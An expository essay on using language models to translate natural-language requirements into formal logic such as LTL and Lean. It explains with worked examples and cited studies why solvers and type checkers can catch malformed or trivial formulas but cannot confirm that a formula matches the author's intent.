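# What formal verification of a neural translator's output shows about whether the translation matches intent

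## From a written requirement to a checked formula

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a program, a circuit or a proof has a precisely stated property. The property must be written in a formal language, with fixed grammar and meaning, because software cannot prove anything about a loose English sentence. Translating requirements into such a language is skilled and error-prone work, and for decades specialists did it by hand or with templates. Language models can now translate an engineer's or a mathematician's own words, and verification tools then test the resulting formula. These tests settle some questions, but a machine has much more difficulty checking whether the formula captures what the engineer or mathematician meant.

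An author starts with an *intent*, which is what they want to allow and rule out, including whatever seemed too obvious to write down. The *requirement* is the text they write. A *neural translator*, a language model prompted or trained for the task, turns the requirement into a *formula*. A *backend*, which is a solver, model checker or proof checker, can test the formula alone, for instance to find out whether anything could satisfy it. It can also test something else against the formula, such as a machine design that should obey it or a proof that should establish it.

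A written requirement can leave out part of what its author means before translation starts. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another expects 1, 3, 4, with every copy of the repeated number removed. Both could have typed the same request, and no translator can tell from the words alone which result the user wants.

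The backends differ in what they accept and return. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a first-order formula about numbers, arrays or similar objects and tries to determine whether any values make it true. SMT-LIB maintains the standard input language for SMT solvers. According to IEEE's *Model Checking*, a model checker searches every possible execution of a finite-state model of a system for a violation of a given property, and returns the offending sequence of states if it finds one. Lean is an interactive theorem prover. People and programs may construct a proof however they like, and a small kernel then checks each step.

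### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, suits requirements on machines that keep running. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions ("atoms"), named statements such as "the light is on" that are either true or false at a given moment. A behaviour, also called a trace, is an infinite sequence of discrete time steps with a record of which atoms are true at each one. Every LTL formula is true of some set of behaviours, possibly empty, and false of the rest.

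Besides the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then"), four temporal operators matter most:

- G p, "always p": p is true now and at every later step.
- F p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.
- p W q, "p weak until q": the same, except that q may never come, in which case p stays true for ever.

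So G(door_open → light_on), an example from the documentation of the LTL library Spot, requires the light to be on whenever the door is open. The exact link between the two untils, as Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* gives it in a catalogue of ready-made temporal formulas, is

p W q = (G p) ∨ (p U q).

If q is already true at the first step, both untils hold at once, whatever p is doing.

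The English word "until" sometimes implies that the awaited event will happen and sometimes does not, whereas U always does. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that people also mistake U for W. This mistake recurred across the study's tasks, among researchers as well as students. When asked to translate short English sentences into LTL, students got 47% wrong in the two rounds with comparable questions, and 29 researchers with prior exposure to the logic got 28% wrong. The questions had already divided an earlier class, so these rates probably overstate how often people make mistakes on routine requirements, but they show that people can get even short formulas wrong.

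### Four translations of one sentence

Consider the requirement "When the door opens, the heater must stay off until the door is closed." Let o be true at any step at which the door opens, h at any step at which the heater is on, and c at any step at which the door is closed. A translator might plausibly produce any of these:

- **A = G(o → (¬h W c)).** Whenever the door opens, the heater is off from that step until the door is closed. If nobody ever closes the door, the heater stays off for good.
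- **B = G(o → (¬h U c)).** The same, and in addition every opening must have a closing after it.
- **C = (G o) → (¬h W c).** If the door opens at every single step for ever, then the heater is off from the first step until the door is closed. If there is even one step at which the door does not open, C demands nothing at all.
- **D = G(o → ¬h).** The heater is off at the step at which the door opens. One step later it may come on again, with the door still open.

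The differences are easier to see on particular behaviours. In each row below, the door opens once, at step 1.

| Behaviour | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater off at steps 1 to 3, door closed from step 3, heater on from step 4 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Heater off from step 1 for ever, door never closed | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Heater off at step 1 but on from step 2, door closed from step 3 | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
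| Heater on throughout, door closed from step 3 | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |

Hardly anyone who wrote the English sentence could have meant C or D, but it could mean either A or B. B is equivalent to A together with G(o → F c), "every opening is eventually followed by a closing". If somebody props the door open and leaves, a heater controller that works perfectly meets the requirement under A but fails it under B. An engineer specifying the controller alone probably wants A, while one specifying the whole room, with a motor that shuts the door, may well want B.

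The pattern catalogue offers another reading. Its formula for "P is false after Q until R" is equivalent to A, with h for P, o for Q and c for R. The catalogue also has a formula for "P is false between Q and R", which applies only if R occurs later. On that reading, a door that stays open forever places no restriction on the heater. A specialist working from the catalogue has to choose between these scopes and so at least notices the choice, whereas a neural translator returns one formula that leaves the choice implicit.

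C is just A with a parenthesis moved, which is an easy mistake to make. The prompt for *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), an early translator built on large language models, contains a worked example in which "Globally if a holds then c is true until b" becomes "G a -> c U b", with no parentheses. By the usual convention, G binds more tightly than the arrow, so the formula as printed has the structure of C, which means that if a holds forever, then c holds until b.

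In the same work, Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences that would be hard to translate, each with the formula the expert had in mind. At least 9 of the 36 sentences were ambiguous. One read "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant that b holds either immediately or one step later. The tool produced a formula in which b holds exactly two steps later, and many readers would instead expect b to hold at both of the next two steps. Because the experts were trying to write difficult sentences, these results don't show how often ordinary requirements are ambiguous. Still, the experts were specialists in temporal logic, and a careful reader would not always have reached the formula they intended.

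### Faithful, too weak, too strong

Let I be the set of behaviours that the author intends to allow, and let ⟦φ⟧ be the set of behaviours that a formula φ allows. Then φ is

- *faithful* if ⟦φ⟧ = I;
- *too weak* if ⟦φ⟧ ⊈ I, so that φ allows at least one behaviour the author wants to rule out;
- *too strong* if I ⊈ ⟦φ⟧, so that φ forbids at least one behaviour the author wants to allow.

If the author intends A, formula B is too strong because it forbids the second behaviour in the table, and C and D are too weak. If the author intends B, A is too weak. Only the author's intent differs between the two cases, so inspecting the formulas alone cannot show which one is faithful.

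A formula can also be both too strong and too weak. Suppose the door can open and close within a single step, so that o and c are both true there. A then allows the heater to stay on at that step, because the wait for c ends as soon as it begins, but D forbids it. If the author intends A, D is then too strong as well as too weak.

A formula that is too strong is easier to notice than one that is too weak. Some acceptable system will fail the overly strong formula, and the engineer who investigates the failure may spot the mistake. If the formula is too weak, a faulty system can pass, and the welcome result gives the engineer little reason to look for a mistake.

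Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, also define a correct translation as one that allows exactly the input–output pairs the user intends. They add that no tool can check this automatically, because only the user knows which pairs they intend.

Dai and colleagues and Lahiri use "sound" and "complete" in opposite ways. Dai and colleagues call a formula sound if every behaviour it admits is intended, and complete if it admits every intended behaviour, so an unsound formula is too weak. For Lahiri, a sound specification does not reject valid implementations and a complete one rejects incorrect ones, so an unsound specification is too strong. One of Lahiri's examples is a specification for a program that should return the elements common to two arrays. It requires that everything in the result appear in both arrays and that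 the result contain no repeats. An empty result always satisfies these requirements, even when the arrays have elements in common. Lahiri calls this specification sound but incomplete, while by Dai and colleagues' definitions it is complete but unsound.

*SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications for existing programs, defines soundness and completeness in the same direction as Lahiri, but judges a specification against the program's code. A sound specification allows everything the program can do, and a complete one allows nothing else. The code itself may differ from what anyone intended.

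"Too weak" and "too strong" avoid the clash and leave "sound" free for its other common use, describing backends. A backend is sound if whatever it reports about a formula is true of that formula. Software bugs can break this kind of soundness. The release notes for Lean (2026) record that version 4.32.2, of July 28, fixed a flaw through which a malicious program could get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Fixing such a flaw restores confidence in the backend's reports but doesn't correct a formula that was already wrong when it reached the backend.

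### NeuroNL2LTL, a working pipeline

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a system that translates English requirements into LTL formulas and checks them. The requirements come from thirteen fields, including aerospace, robotics and medical devices.

The first component, a neural encoder, takes as input the requirement, a label for the field, and a glossary that states in English what each atom stands for. For the heater, the glossary would state, for example, that o means "the door opens"; without it, the input would not specify which letter stands for which event. The encoder started as Flan-T5-XL, a general language model with three billion parameters. Quansah and Bonnah trained it further on about five billion tokens of technical documents, then on some 180,000 requirements with known translations, and finally with a reward for output that passes the backend's checks.

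The encoder writes in an Intermediate Technical Language rather than directly in LTL. This language is a stilted English whose keywords correspond one to one with logical operators. Candidate A is written "always, if o, then not h weakly until c", and candidate C is written "if always, o, then not h weakly until c". As the encoder generates each string, a grammar blocks any next word that would make the string impossible to parse, although some malformed strings still get through.

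Next, a deterministic parser with no learned parts converts the intermediate string into LTL. Quansah and Bonnah tested the conversion by translating 15 million formulas into the intermediate language and back, and every one returned as an equivalent formula. Their printed translation rules contain no parentheses, and under those rules alone G(p ∧ q) and (G p) ∧ q would both become "always, p and q". The grammar they ran must therefore mark scope in some way that the printed rules omit, or the test would have failed.

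The parser passes its result to Spot, an open-source library for LTL formulas and automata. Spot turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence of steps and accepts it if the run visits some accepting state infinitely often. The formula is *satisfiable* if the automaton accepts at least one sequence, and a contradiction otherwise. Spot then checks the formula's negation in the same way. If nothing satisfies the negation, the formula is a tautology and constrains nothing. A formula that is neither a contradiction nor a tautology is *non-trivial*.

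Strings that fail to parse, and formulas that fail either of Spot's tests, go to a repair module. The module first tries a ranked list of small edits, such as adding or deleting a parenthesis, inserting a missing operator, or changing "eventual" to "eventually", and keeps the first one that makes the string parse. If none works, a second neural network proposes changes to the syntax tree. The parser and Spot then check the repaired string again. If both repair methods fail, the system returns nothing.

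As Quansah and Bonnah describe them, neither layer uses the English requirement, so a repair can fix the grammar and still produce the wrong structure. For example, putting parentheses around the wrong words turns A's string into "always, ((if o, then not h) weakly until c)". The formula is well-formed, and it is equivalent to D for a door that cannot open and be closed in the same step.

The system also has a decoder that uses the glossary to explain a formula in English, so that someone who knows the machinery but not the logic can understand what the formula requires.

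Quansah and Bonnah hold that the conversion from the intermediate language to LTL is correct by construction, but they claim no formal guarantee for the encoder. Spot's two tests are sound and complete for LTL over infinite traces, so they pass a formula exactly when it is satisfiable and non-trivial. On the test set, 86% of outputs passed every check, but only 28% were equivalent to the formula the benchmark treats as correct. Quansah and Bonnah therefore call the backend a filter, which can reject an obviously wrong translation but cannot verify that a translation matches intent. They describe the system's output as "a proposal that downstream processes, including human review, may validate further".

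## Why the backend never sees the intent

A better solver would not narrow the gap between the 86% of NeuroNL2LTL's outputs that passed every check and the 28% that matched the benchmark, because Spot's two tests already give the right answer every time. The trouble is that the intent is never among the solver's inputs. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. A backend examines formal expressions. It takes a formula alone, or a formula together with another formal object such as a machine design, a program or a proof, and its verdict depends on nothing else.
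2. Before the translation, the author's intent exists in no formal expression. If it did, nobody would need the translator.
3. So whatever an automatic check compares the formula with is a stand-in for the intent, and the check cannot establish that the stand-in is right.

In the heater example, two engineers type the same sentence, but one means A and the other means B. The translator returns A to both, so the backend receives the same formula twice and gives the same report twice, although A is faithful only for the first engineer. A program that judged faithfulness from the formula would also give both engineers the same verdict, and it would be wrong about one of them. Reading the English sentence as well would not help, because both engineers typed the same one.

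Any check V that computes its verdict only from a requirement r, a formula φ and other files x does not take the author's intent as an input. If two authors with different intents I₁ and I₂ submit the same r, φ and x, V returns the same verdict to both, even though the meaning of the formula, ⟦φ⟧, can equal at most one of I₁ and I₂. This applies both to solvers and to language models that judge whether a sentence and a formula match.

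The argument does not rule out good guesses. If 99 in 100 people who wrote the heater sentence meant A, a program that always answered A would be right 99% of the time. But that figure would come from surveying those people, since it can't be derived from the formula.

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a still smaller example, in which a translator receives the sentence "There are infinitely many odd numbers", misreads "odd" as "prime", and translates the misread sentence perfectly. Lean accepts the result because there are infinitely many primes and its input doesn't mention odd numbers.

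### Where the argument comes from

This worry long predates neural translation. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) opened a well-known attack on program verification with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. Rosser asked how someone who proposes a precise definition of logical correctness will show that it matches the vague feeling it is supposed to capture. He held that "intuition is the final authority". Replying in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a developer of statistical software divided software errors into mistakes in implementing a specification and mistakes in the specification itself, and could not recall one case in ten years where a correctness proof would have helped.

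Smith (1985) develops this point fully in *The Limits of Correctness*. A correctness proof relates two formal descriptions, a specification of what should happen and a program that describes how to make it happen. The proof establishes that anything obeying the program satisfies the specification, but people make mistakes in writing both. Smith's example is a program that splits a number C into two factors, with the specification "produce A and B such that A × B = C". The programmer completes the proof, tries the program on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The programmer then adds that neither factor may be 1, but −1 and −14 would satisfy the new specification too. The proof is valid each time, but the specification is too weak to exclude answers the programmer doesn't want.

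Smith wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and call such results "relative consistency". Cohn, reporting on proofs about the Viper microprocessor, also cautioned against using "verification" carelessly. Smith still thought the proofs useful, because people who attempt one have to spell out assumptions they had left vague and often find bugs that the finished proof would never have revealed.

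Smith describes a second gap, between the model behind a specification and the world. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The designers had not considered the moon, and Smith saw no reason to believe that they would have done so while writing a formal specification and proving the software correct against it.

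Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave studied this second gap in requirements engineering. They separated a requirement, which concerns the world, from a specification, which concerns what the machine does at its boundary with the world, and asked for explicit assumptions to connect the two. The heater sentence is about a door, but a controller reads a switch on the door frame. If the switch jams, a controller that meets its specification will heat a room with the door open. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Nancy Leveson traces "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements and holds that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

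Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, is often cited in this context but concerns the gap between a program and the physical machine that runs it. Fetzer argued that people can prove things about algorithms because they are logical structures, but that programs are causal models of those structures, and no proof could guarantee how they perform, even in theory. One angry reply, *Editorial Process Verification*, objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, answers that verifying a program means comparing it with some specification S, and if S is logically equivalent to TRUE, the proof takes one inference. This refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but it also shows that a successful verification can establish very little, since every program satisfies TRUE.

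Barwise (1989) separates the two disputes in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. One is about whether a program carries out a given algorithm, and the other is about whether the whole system does the job people want done. Barwise thought Fetzer too pessimistic about the first, because computer scientists have unusually good models of computers. Paulson (2025) makes a compatible point in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Programmers normally assume that the hardware and the compiler work, and somebody has to deal with each such assumption, though not necessarily by formal proof. Barwise was more pessimistic about the second question, because models of users and surroundings are much worse. He added that errors commonly enter between the English description and the formal specification.

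Barwise also points out that people can have excellent grounds for believing that a mathematical model fits what it models, even though there is usually no way to prove it. Often the grounds are a record of successful predictions. For the Lebesgue integral, as a model of the everyday notion of area, Barwise thinks they come very close to a mathematical proof. So although no backend can certify a translation, people may still be able to know whether it is right.

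The philosophers of logic Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda judge a formula by the arguments it appears in. It should be *reliable*, meaning that if the logic counts an argument containing it as valid, competent speakers should find the corresponding argument in ordinary language correct. It should also be *ambitious*, meaning that it captures as many of the intuitively correct arguments as possible. If the engineer means A, then B is unreliable, because it follows from B and "the door opens" that the door will later be closed, which this engineer never said. D is not ambitious enough, because "the heater is off" does not follow from D and "the door opened a moment ago and has not been closed since". An unreliable formula is too strong, and one that is not ambitious enough is too weak. A solver can work out which arguments are valid, but only speakers can say which ones they accept.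 Peregrin and Svoboda, like Georg Brun, therefore describe formalization as mutual adjustment, in which people revise formulas in the light of their judgements about arguments, and sometimes revise those judgements in the light of the formulas.

### Partial standards and second opinions

Premise 2 is too strong, because part of an intent may be formal before translation. The author may already have test cases, an older specification or safety rules. Dai and colleagues used test cases to evaluate specifications, checking whether each one accepted known correct input–output pairs and rejected the outputs of deliberately broken programs. One of their tasks asks for the largest position at which a list's entry is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the answer is 1, counting positions from 0. A solver can decide whether a formula allows that answer,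 and if the author endorses the example, a formula that forbids it is wrong.

The premise still holds in a weaker form, which is that no formal expression captures the *whole* intent before the translation. The most common wrong formula for that task, which came up in 8 of 30 attempts, accepted the right answer on every correct example in the tests. It also accepted −1 for every list, which only an example of a wrong answer could expose. Dai and colleagues point out that rejecting a broken program shows only that a specification excludes at least one wrong output.

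The choice of example matters just as much with the heater. If the author supplies only the behaviour in which the heater waits for the door to close and then comes on, all four candidates pass. If the author adds that the heater must not come on at step 2 while the door is still open, C and D fail. To separate A from B, the author has to think of the case where the door never closes, and an author who had thought of that would probably have written a clearer sentence.

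Comparing a formula with a second, independently written formalization can reveal an error, but it can't establish that either one matches the intent. A solver can often decide whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one is unfaithful. If they are, both may still be unfaithful, and adding a third formula leaves the same problem. Engineers face a similar regress when they try to include the physical world in a specification. In a 2020 mailing-list thread, *Correctness by Construction*, whose subject line continues "tortoises all the way down", David Crocker suggested including a model of the external physical system among the formal requirements. Somebody then has to check whether that model is accurate.

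Translating back into English leads to the same regress. Bastounis and colleagues note that one would need to show that the back-translation is faithful, which is the original problem in the opposite direction. In *VeriTrans*, Liu, Srivastva and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns requirements into propositional logic and back again, then scores how closely the words of the two English texts agree. They state that this does not test whether the requirement and the formula are equivalent, and they place semantic correctness outside the scope of their work. For example, "If the door is open, the heater is off" and "If the heater is off, the door is open" differ in meaning but contain exactly the same words, so a score based on counts of single words would treat them as identical.

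In practice, the regress of checking one formula against another stops when a person reads something and accepts it. A second formula can still be useful, because comparing two translations that fail in different ways reveals an error. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct translation the more often the translators make the same mistakes.

### If only the letter counts

A backend cannot directly compare a formula with a requirement written in English, because the requirement, like the client's intent, is not a formal expression. A supplier might argue that the formula only has to match the text the client signed, not what the client privately had in mind. This argument has some merit, because the text is public and both parties in a dispute can point to it. But somebody still has to decide what the words mean.

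It is also unclear whether anyone wants only the literal terms of a specification met. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator from an outside supplier under a contract meant to be precise enough to guarantee satisfaction. The refrigerator must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use at most 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag could meet those terms, as could a machine that weighs more than a ton or one that flings projectiles when the door opens. The terms are also too strict, because a customer who unplugs the refrigerator or puts a running toaster inside will find it outside the temperature range and could complain that it is not a refrigerator. Smith concludes that people always read contracts using background common sense that nobody could write down in full. A formula is interpreted without that common sense.

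Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give a measured case of what happens when answers fit the letter. Over a week in December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's database of Paul Erdős's questions listed as open. Aletheia includes a component that checks solutions in natural language, and it left 212 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians marked 12 of these as ambiguous and graded the other 200:

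| Grade | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct for some reading of the wording, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

About four in five of the 63 technically correct answers did not address the intended problem. In some cases the website, or Erdős, had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. More often a technical term had several accepted meanings and Aletheia picked the wrong one, for example by confusing two kinds of convolution. The database explains its conventions, but the team had not given them to Aletheia. Of the 13 answers that did address the intended problem, 5 identified a solution already in the literature, 4 rediscovered one, 2 settled part of a problem, and 2 settled a whole problem for what seemed to be the first time.

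The four-in-five figure can't be taken as a typical rate of misunderstanding, because the problems were all listed as open. A mathematician had at least searched for published answers to the intended versions and found none, while a version made easy by accident could be solved at once. This selection raises the share of misreadings among the correct answers. A glossary of conventions would also have prevented many of them. The study still shows that many correct answers can miss the intended problem, and that relevance can be harder to assess than correctness. Feng and colleagues spent the most time checking whether solutions were already published and whether they addressed the intended problem, and they note that formal verification would not have helped with either.

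Their most instructive case is problem 75. It asks for a graph whose chromatic number, the number of colours needed so that no two linked points share one, is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity. Every finite part of the graph must also contain a large set of points with no links between them. Aletheia answered correctly, using a theorem from 2020. A second internal model tackled a harder version and produced a construction that worked after the mathematicians repaired one step by assuming the continuum hypothesis. Outside experts then pointed out that the problem should also have required the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. The second model's graph has more. Erdős had misstated the problem in a 1995 paper, though he had stated it correctly elsewhere. Bloom's site copied the 1995 version accurately, and a perfect translation of that text into Lean would have reproduced the mistake.

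### Intent that nobody has settled

Erdős had a definite problem in mind, but an author may not have decided what they intend until somebody asks. Dai and colleagues found such a case in a standard programming task, which asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. The description does not say what should happen when the first word is empty. When they had a model write the specification in two specially constructed formal languages, eight of ten attempts in one language handled the empty word one way, and all ten in the other handled it the opposite way. Dai and colleagues conclude that such a disagreement can show that there is a choice to make, but that only the user can make it.

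The difficulty grows when several people are involved. Smith describes a chain in which the people want peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and so on down to a technician who writes a program to tell two volts from four on a particular wire. Smith asks whose intent counts if "correct" means doing what somebody intended.

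In these cases the set I of intended behaviours does not exist yet, or several people hold different ones, so the question "is this formula faithful?" has no answer yet. The backend still cannot take the intent as input, because nobody has decided what it is. If the engineer has never thought about a door that stays open, both A and B are acceptable until the engineer chooses, so a good tool should output a question about that door.

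### The ambiguity theorem

Bastounis and colleagues' main example is a Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof that differs from the written proof. They also prove a theorem that appears to go much further, which they summarize by saying that faithful machine translation of mathematics is "harder than any computational problem".

What they mean by ambiguity is unusual. Suppose a textbook lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, with integer coefficients. It picks one of them, pₑ, and defines nₑ as the least natural number n for which the equation

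pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1. The identity is trivial, provided that rₑ exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no nₑ, and the remark is about nothing. This happens with the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, where x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always give a solution.

Lean will accept a translation even then. Its mathematical library has a function that returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translator that uses this function gets nₑ = 0 and rₑ = 1, and Lean confirms the identity. Bastounis and colleagues count this as a mistranslation because the text assumed the existence of a number that does not exist.

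The theorem concerns a translator that must, for every e, either translate the text faithfully or report that it cannot be translated. It therefore has to decide whether nₑ exists, that is, whether *there is* an n such that *for all* x₁, …, xₖ the polynomial is not zero. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks questions by how many times "there is" and "for all" alternate in front of a condition that a computer can check. The question about nₑ is at the second level because it has a "there is" followed by a "for all", whereas the halting problem, whether a given program ever stops, is at the first because it needs only "there is a step at which it stops".

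To show that it is as hard as anything at that level, Bastounis and colleagues use the theorem that settled Hilbert's tenth problem. For any computer program, one can write a polynomial equation in nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. With that polynomial, nₑ exists exactly when the program fails to halt on at least one input. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, even with an oracle that answers every halting question. Adding more alternations to the definition of nₑ produces questions that are as hard as anything at the third level, the fourth, and each level above. The difficulty is arbitrarily high in the sense that no fixed level covers all of these questions.

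This result concerns the worst case, for a single procedure that must handle every e. Particular cases can be easy, as x₁ + x₂ − n shows. The theorem doesn't cover a translator that may also answer "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would often have to give that answer. A translator can also avoid the problem by writing the assumption into the formula: "there is a least such n, and for that n the identity holds". It can do this mechanically for every e, without finding out whether the number exists, which leaves the hard question to whoever tries to prove the formula. A reader of this formula can see the assumption, whereas the default value of 0 hides it, though one could object that the textbook assumed the number's existence and did not assert it.

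Requirements like the heater's don't raise this difficulty. They use a fixed, finite list of atoms, and an algorithm can decide whether any LTL formula is satisfiable or whether two of them are equivalent. These requirements are ambiguous in the ordinary sense that a sentence has two meanings, which the theorem does not address. Even an oracle for every question in arithmetic, which would settle whether nₑ exists for every e, could not determine whether the engineer meant A or B, because that is a fact about the engineer.

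## What parsing and type checking establish

Before a solver can test a formula, a parser has to read it. The parser checks a string of symbols against a grammar and either builds a tree showing which operator applies to what or reports where the string breaks the grammar. For instance, it rejects G(o → (¬h W)) because the weak until has nothing on its right. It accepts all four candidates for the heater sentence, including C, whose misplaced parenthesis produces a different tree. A string that parses has one definite meaning, and every later check depends on that, but the parser never compares the string with the English.

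A parser can check little about an LTL formula beyond its grammar. Any atom can stand where any other does, so a formula with h and c swapped still parses. Lean checks more because every expression has a type, such as natural number, real matrix or set of points. Lean's elaborator, which fills in whatever the writer left implicit, rejects an expression if its parts have the wrong types or if it uses a name that the library does not contain. It can check a theorem that nobody has proved yet, because Lean accepts the placeholder "sorry" in place of a proof. If the elaborator finds no error, the statement compiles. Type checking catches some mistakes of meaning, such as confusing a set with one of its elements, but it misses any mistake that leaves the types correct.

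### A false statement that compiles

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The Lean code defines this statement:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The Lean definition looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 give a counterexample. The definition is too strong because it also rules out solutions containing zeros, while Fermat's theorem concerns only positive whole numbers. Lean still compiles the definition because its types are correct. Buzzard stresses the difference between a statement and its proof, since Lean compiles this false statement but will not compile any proof of it.

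*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious case. A textbook exercise asks for a proof that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation states the same hypotheses and conclusion almost word for word, but it loses the textbook's unstated assumption that every matrix in the set is invertible. Lean's mathematical library defines an inverse for every square matrix, using the zero matrix when no ordinary inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the translated hypotheses but does not contain the identity. One of the two language models that graded the translation gave it 10 out of 10, as did one of three human reviewers.

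### Grammars and intermediate languages

NeuroNL2LTL blocks unparseable words while the encoder is writing. This is a form of grammar-constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every forbidden continuation to zero. For instance, an atom may follow "always, if o, then not", but "and" may not. Since h and c are both atoms, the grammar permits both "not h" and "not c".

When Quansah and Bonnah switched this constraint off, the share of well-formed outputs fell from 93.7% to 86.8%, but the share equivalent to the benchmark's formula fell only from 27.8% to 25.3%. The repair module ran in both versions and fixed some of the syntax errors that the constraint would have prevented. In the full system, parse failures accounted for only 8.7% of all errors.

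The intermediate language made a larger difference. When the encoder wrote LTL directly, equivalence dropped to 16.7% and well-formedness to 78.4%. Stilted English is apparently easier for the model to produce than symbols, but this comparison also removed the grammar constraint, which the system applies only to the intermediate language.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes Req2LTL, a system in which a language model breaks a requirement into a tree instead of rewriting it as a sentence. The model first looks for a scope that covers the whole requirement, such as "globally" or "in navigation mode". It then splits the rest at words like "if", "or" and "until" until only simple facts about components are left. A program checks the tree's shape, requiring that "globally" have exactly one branch below it, that "and" have two, and that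 simple facts appear only at the tips. Fixed rules then turn each node into the matching LTL operator.

A correct tree for the heater sentence has "globally" at the root and the if–then below it. The tree language's grammar also permits an if–then at the root, with "globally" covering only the opening of the door. The fixed rules would correctly convert that tree into C.

Let N(r) be the intermediate text or tree that the model produces from a requirement r, and let T be the conversion into logic. The system's output is T(N(r)). If T preserves meaning exactly, the output is faithful if and only if N(r) is. "Correct by construction" applies to T, not to N, which is a neural network in both systems. Ma and colleagues likewise say that the formula has the right meaning provided that the tree captures the meaning of the requirement.

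The test set for Req2LTL was 112 requirements from two spacecraft control systems, excluding requirements with exact time limits, which LTL can't express. Using GPT-4o, Req2LTL produced 112 well-formed formulas, and 99 of them (88.4%) matched the formulas that experts had agreed on. GPT-4o with a plain request produced well-formed output 89.3% of the time and a correct formula 43.8% of the time. Adding the check on the tree's shape to the rest of Req2LTL raised the share of well-formed outputs from 90.2% to 100%, but the share of correct ones only from 84.8% to 88.4%, so most of the improvement in correctness came from other parts of the system. Without the step-by-step decomposition that guides the neural step, correctness fell to 58.9%.

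Ma and colleagues attribute the 13 remaining errors to ambiguity or missing context in the requirements. One requirement says that a control system should start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a verified command. Req2LTL translated this to mean that the adjustment must happen eventually, which lets the controller wait for an hour. The experts required it at the next step, which would rule out a controller that needs two steps. The syntax checks flagged none of the 13 incorrect formulas. Comparison with the experts' formulas identified them, and engineers then corrected them all within ten minutes by editing a diagram of the trees.

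*Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash on LTL. Across all models and prompts, about half the outputs were well-formed and 24% were equivalent to the reference formula. Results improved when the models built each formula from Python objects, with one kind of object for each operator. The strongest models then matched the reference more than 61% of the time, but over a third of their formulas were still wrong, most often because a temporal operator covered too much or too little of the formula.

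Danso and colleagues also asked the models to check whether formulas were well formed. With the full grammar in the prompt, the models on average accepted 15% of malformed formulas and rejected half of the valid ones. One model rejected a valid formula because an atom had the odd name "wykepokyro". A conventional parser makes neither kind of mistake, so there is no reason to leave this check to a language model.

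### How many compiling statements are wrong

*ProofBridge* (2025), a paper on translating whole proofs into Lean, describes type correctness as the field's standard measure and semantic correctness as far harder to assess. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the two on 227 statements from four open university textbooks: 97 in algebra, 63 in topology, 48 in real analysis and 19 in complex analysis. They had no reference formulas because the books contain no Lean code and a statement can have several faithful translations.

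Zhang and colleagues instead accepted an output if it compiled and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the textbook's statement. Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted. The researchers warn that this agreement is not independent confirmation, because language models tend to make the same errors.

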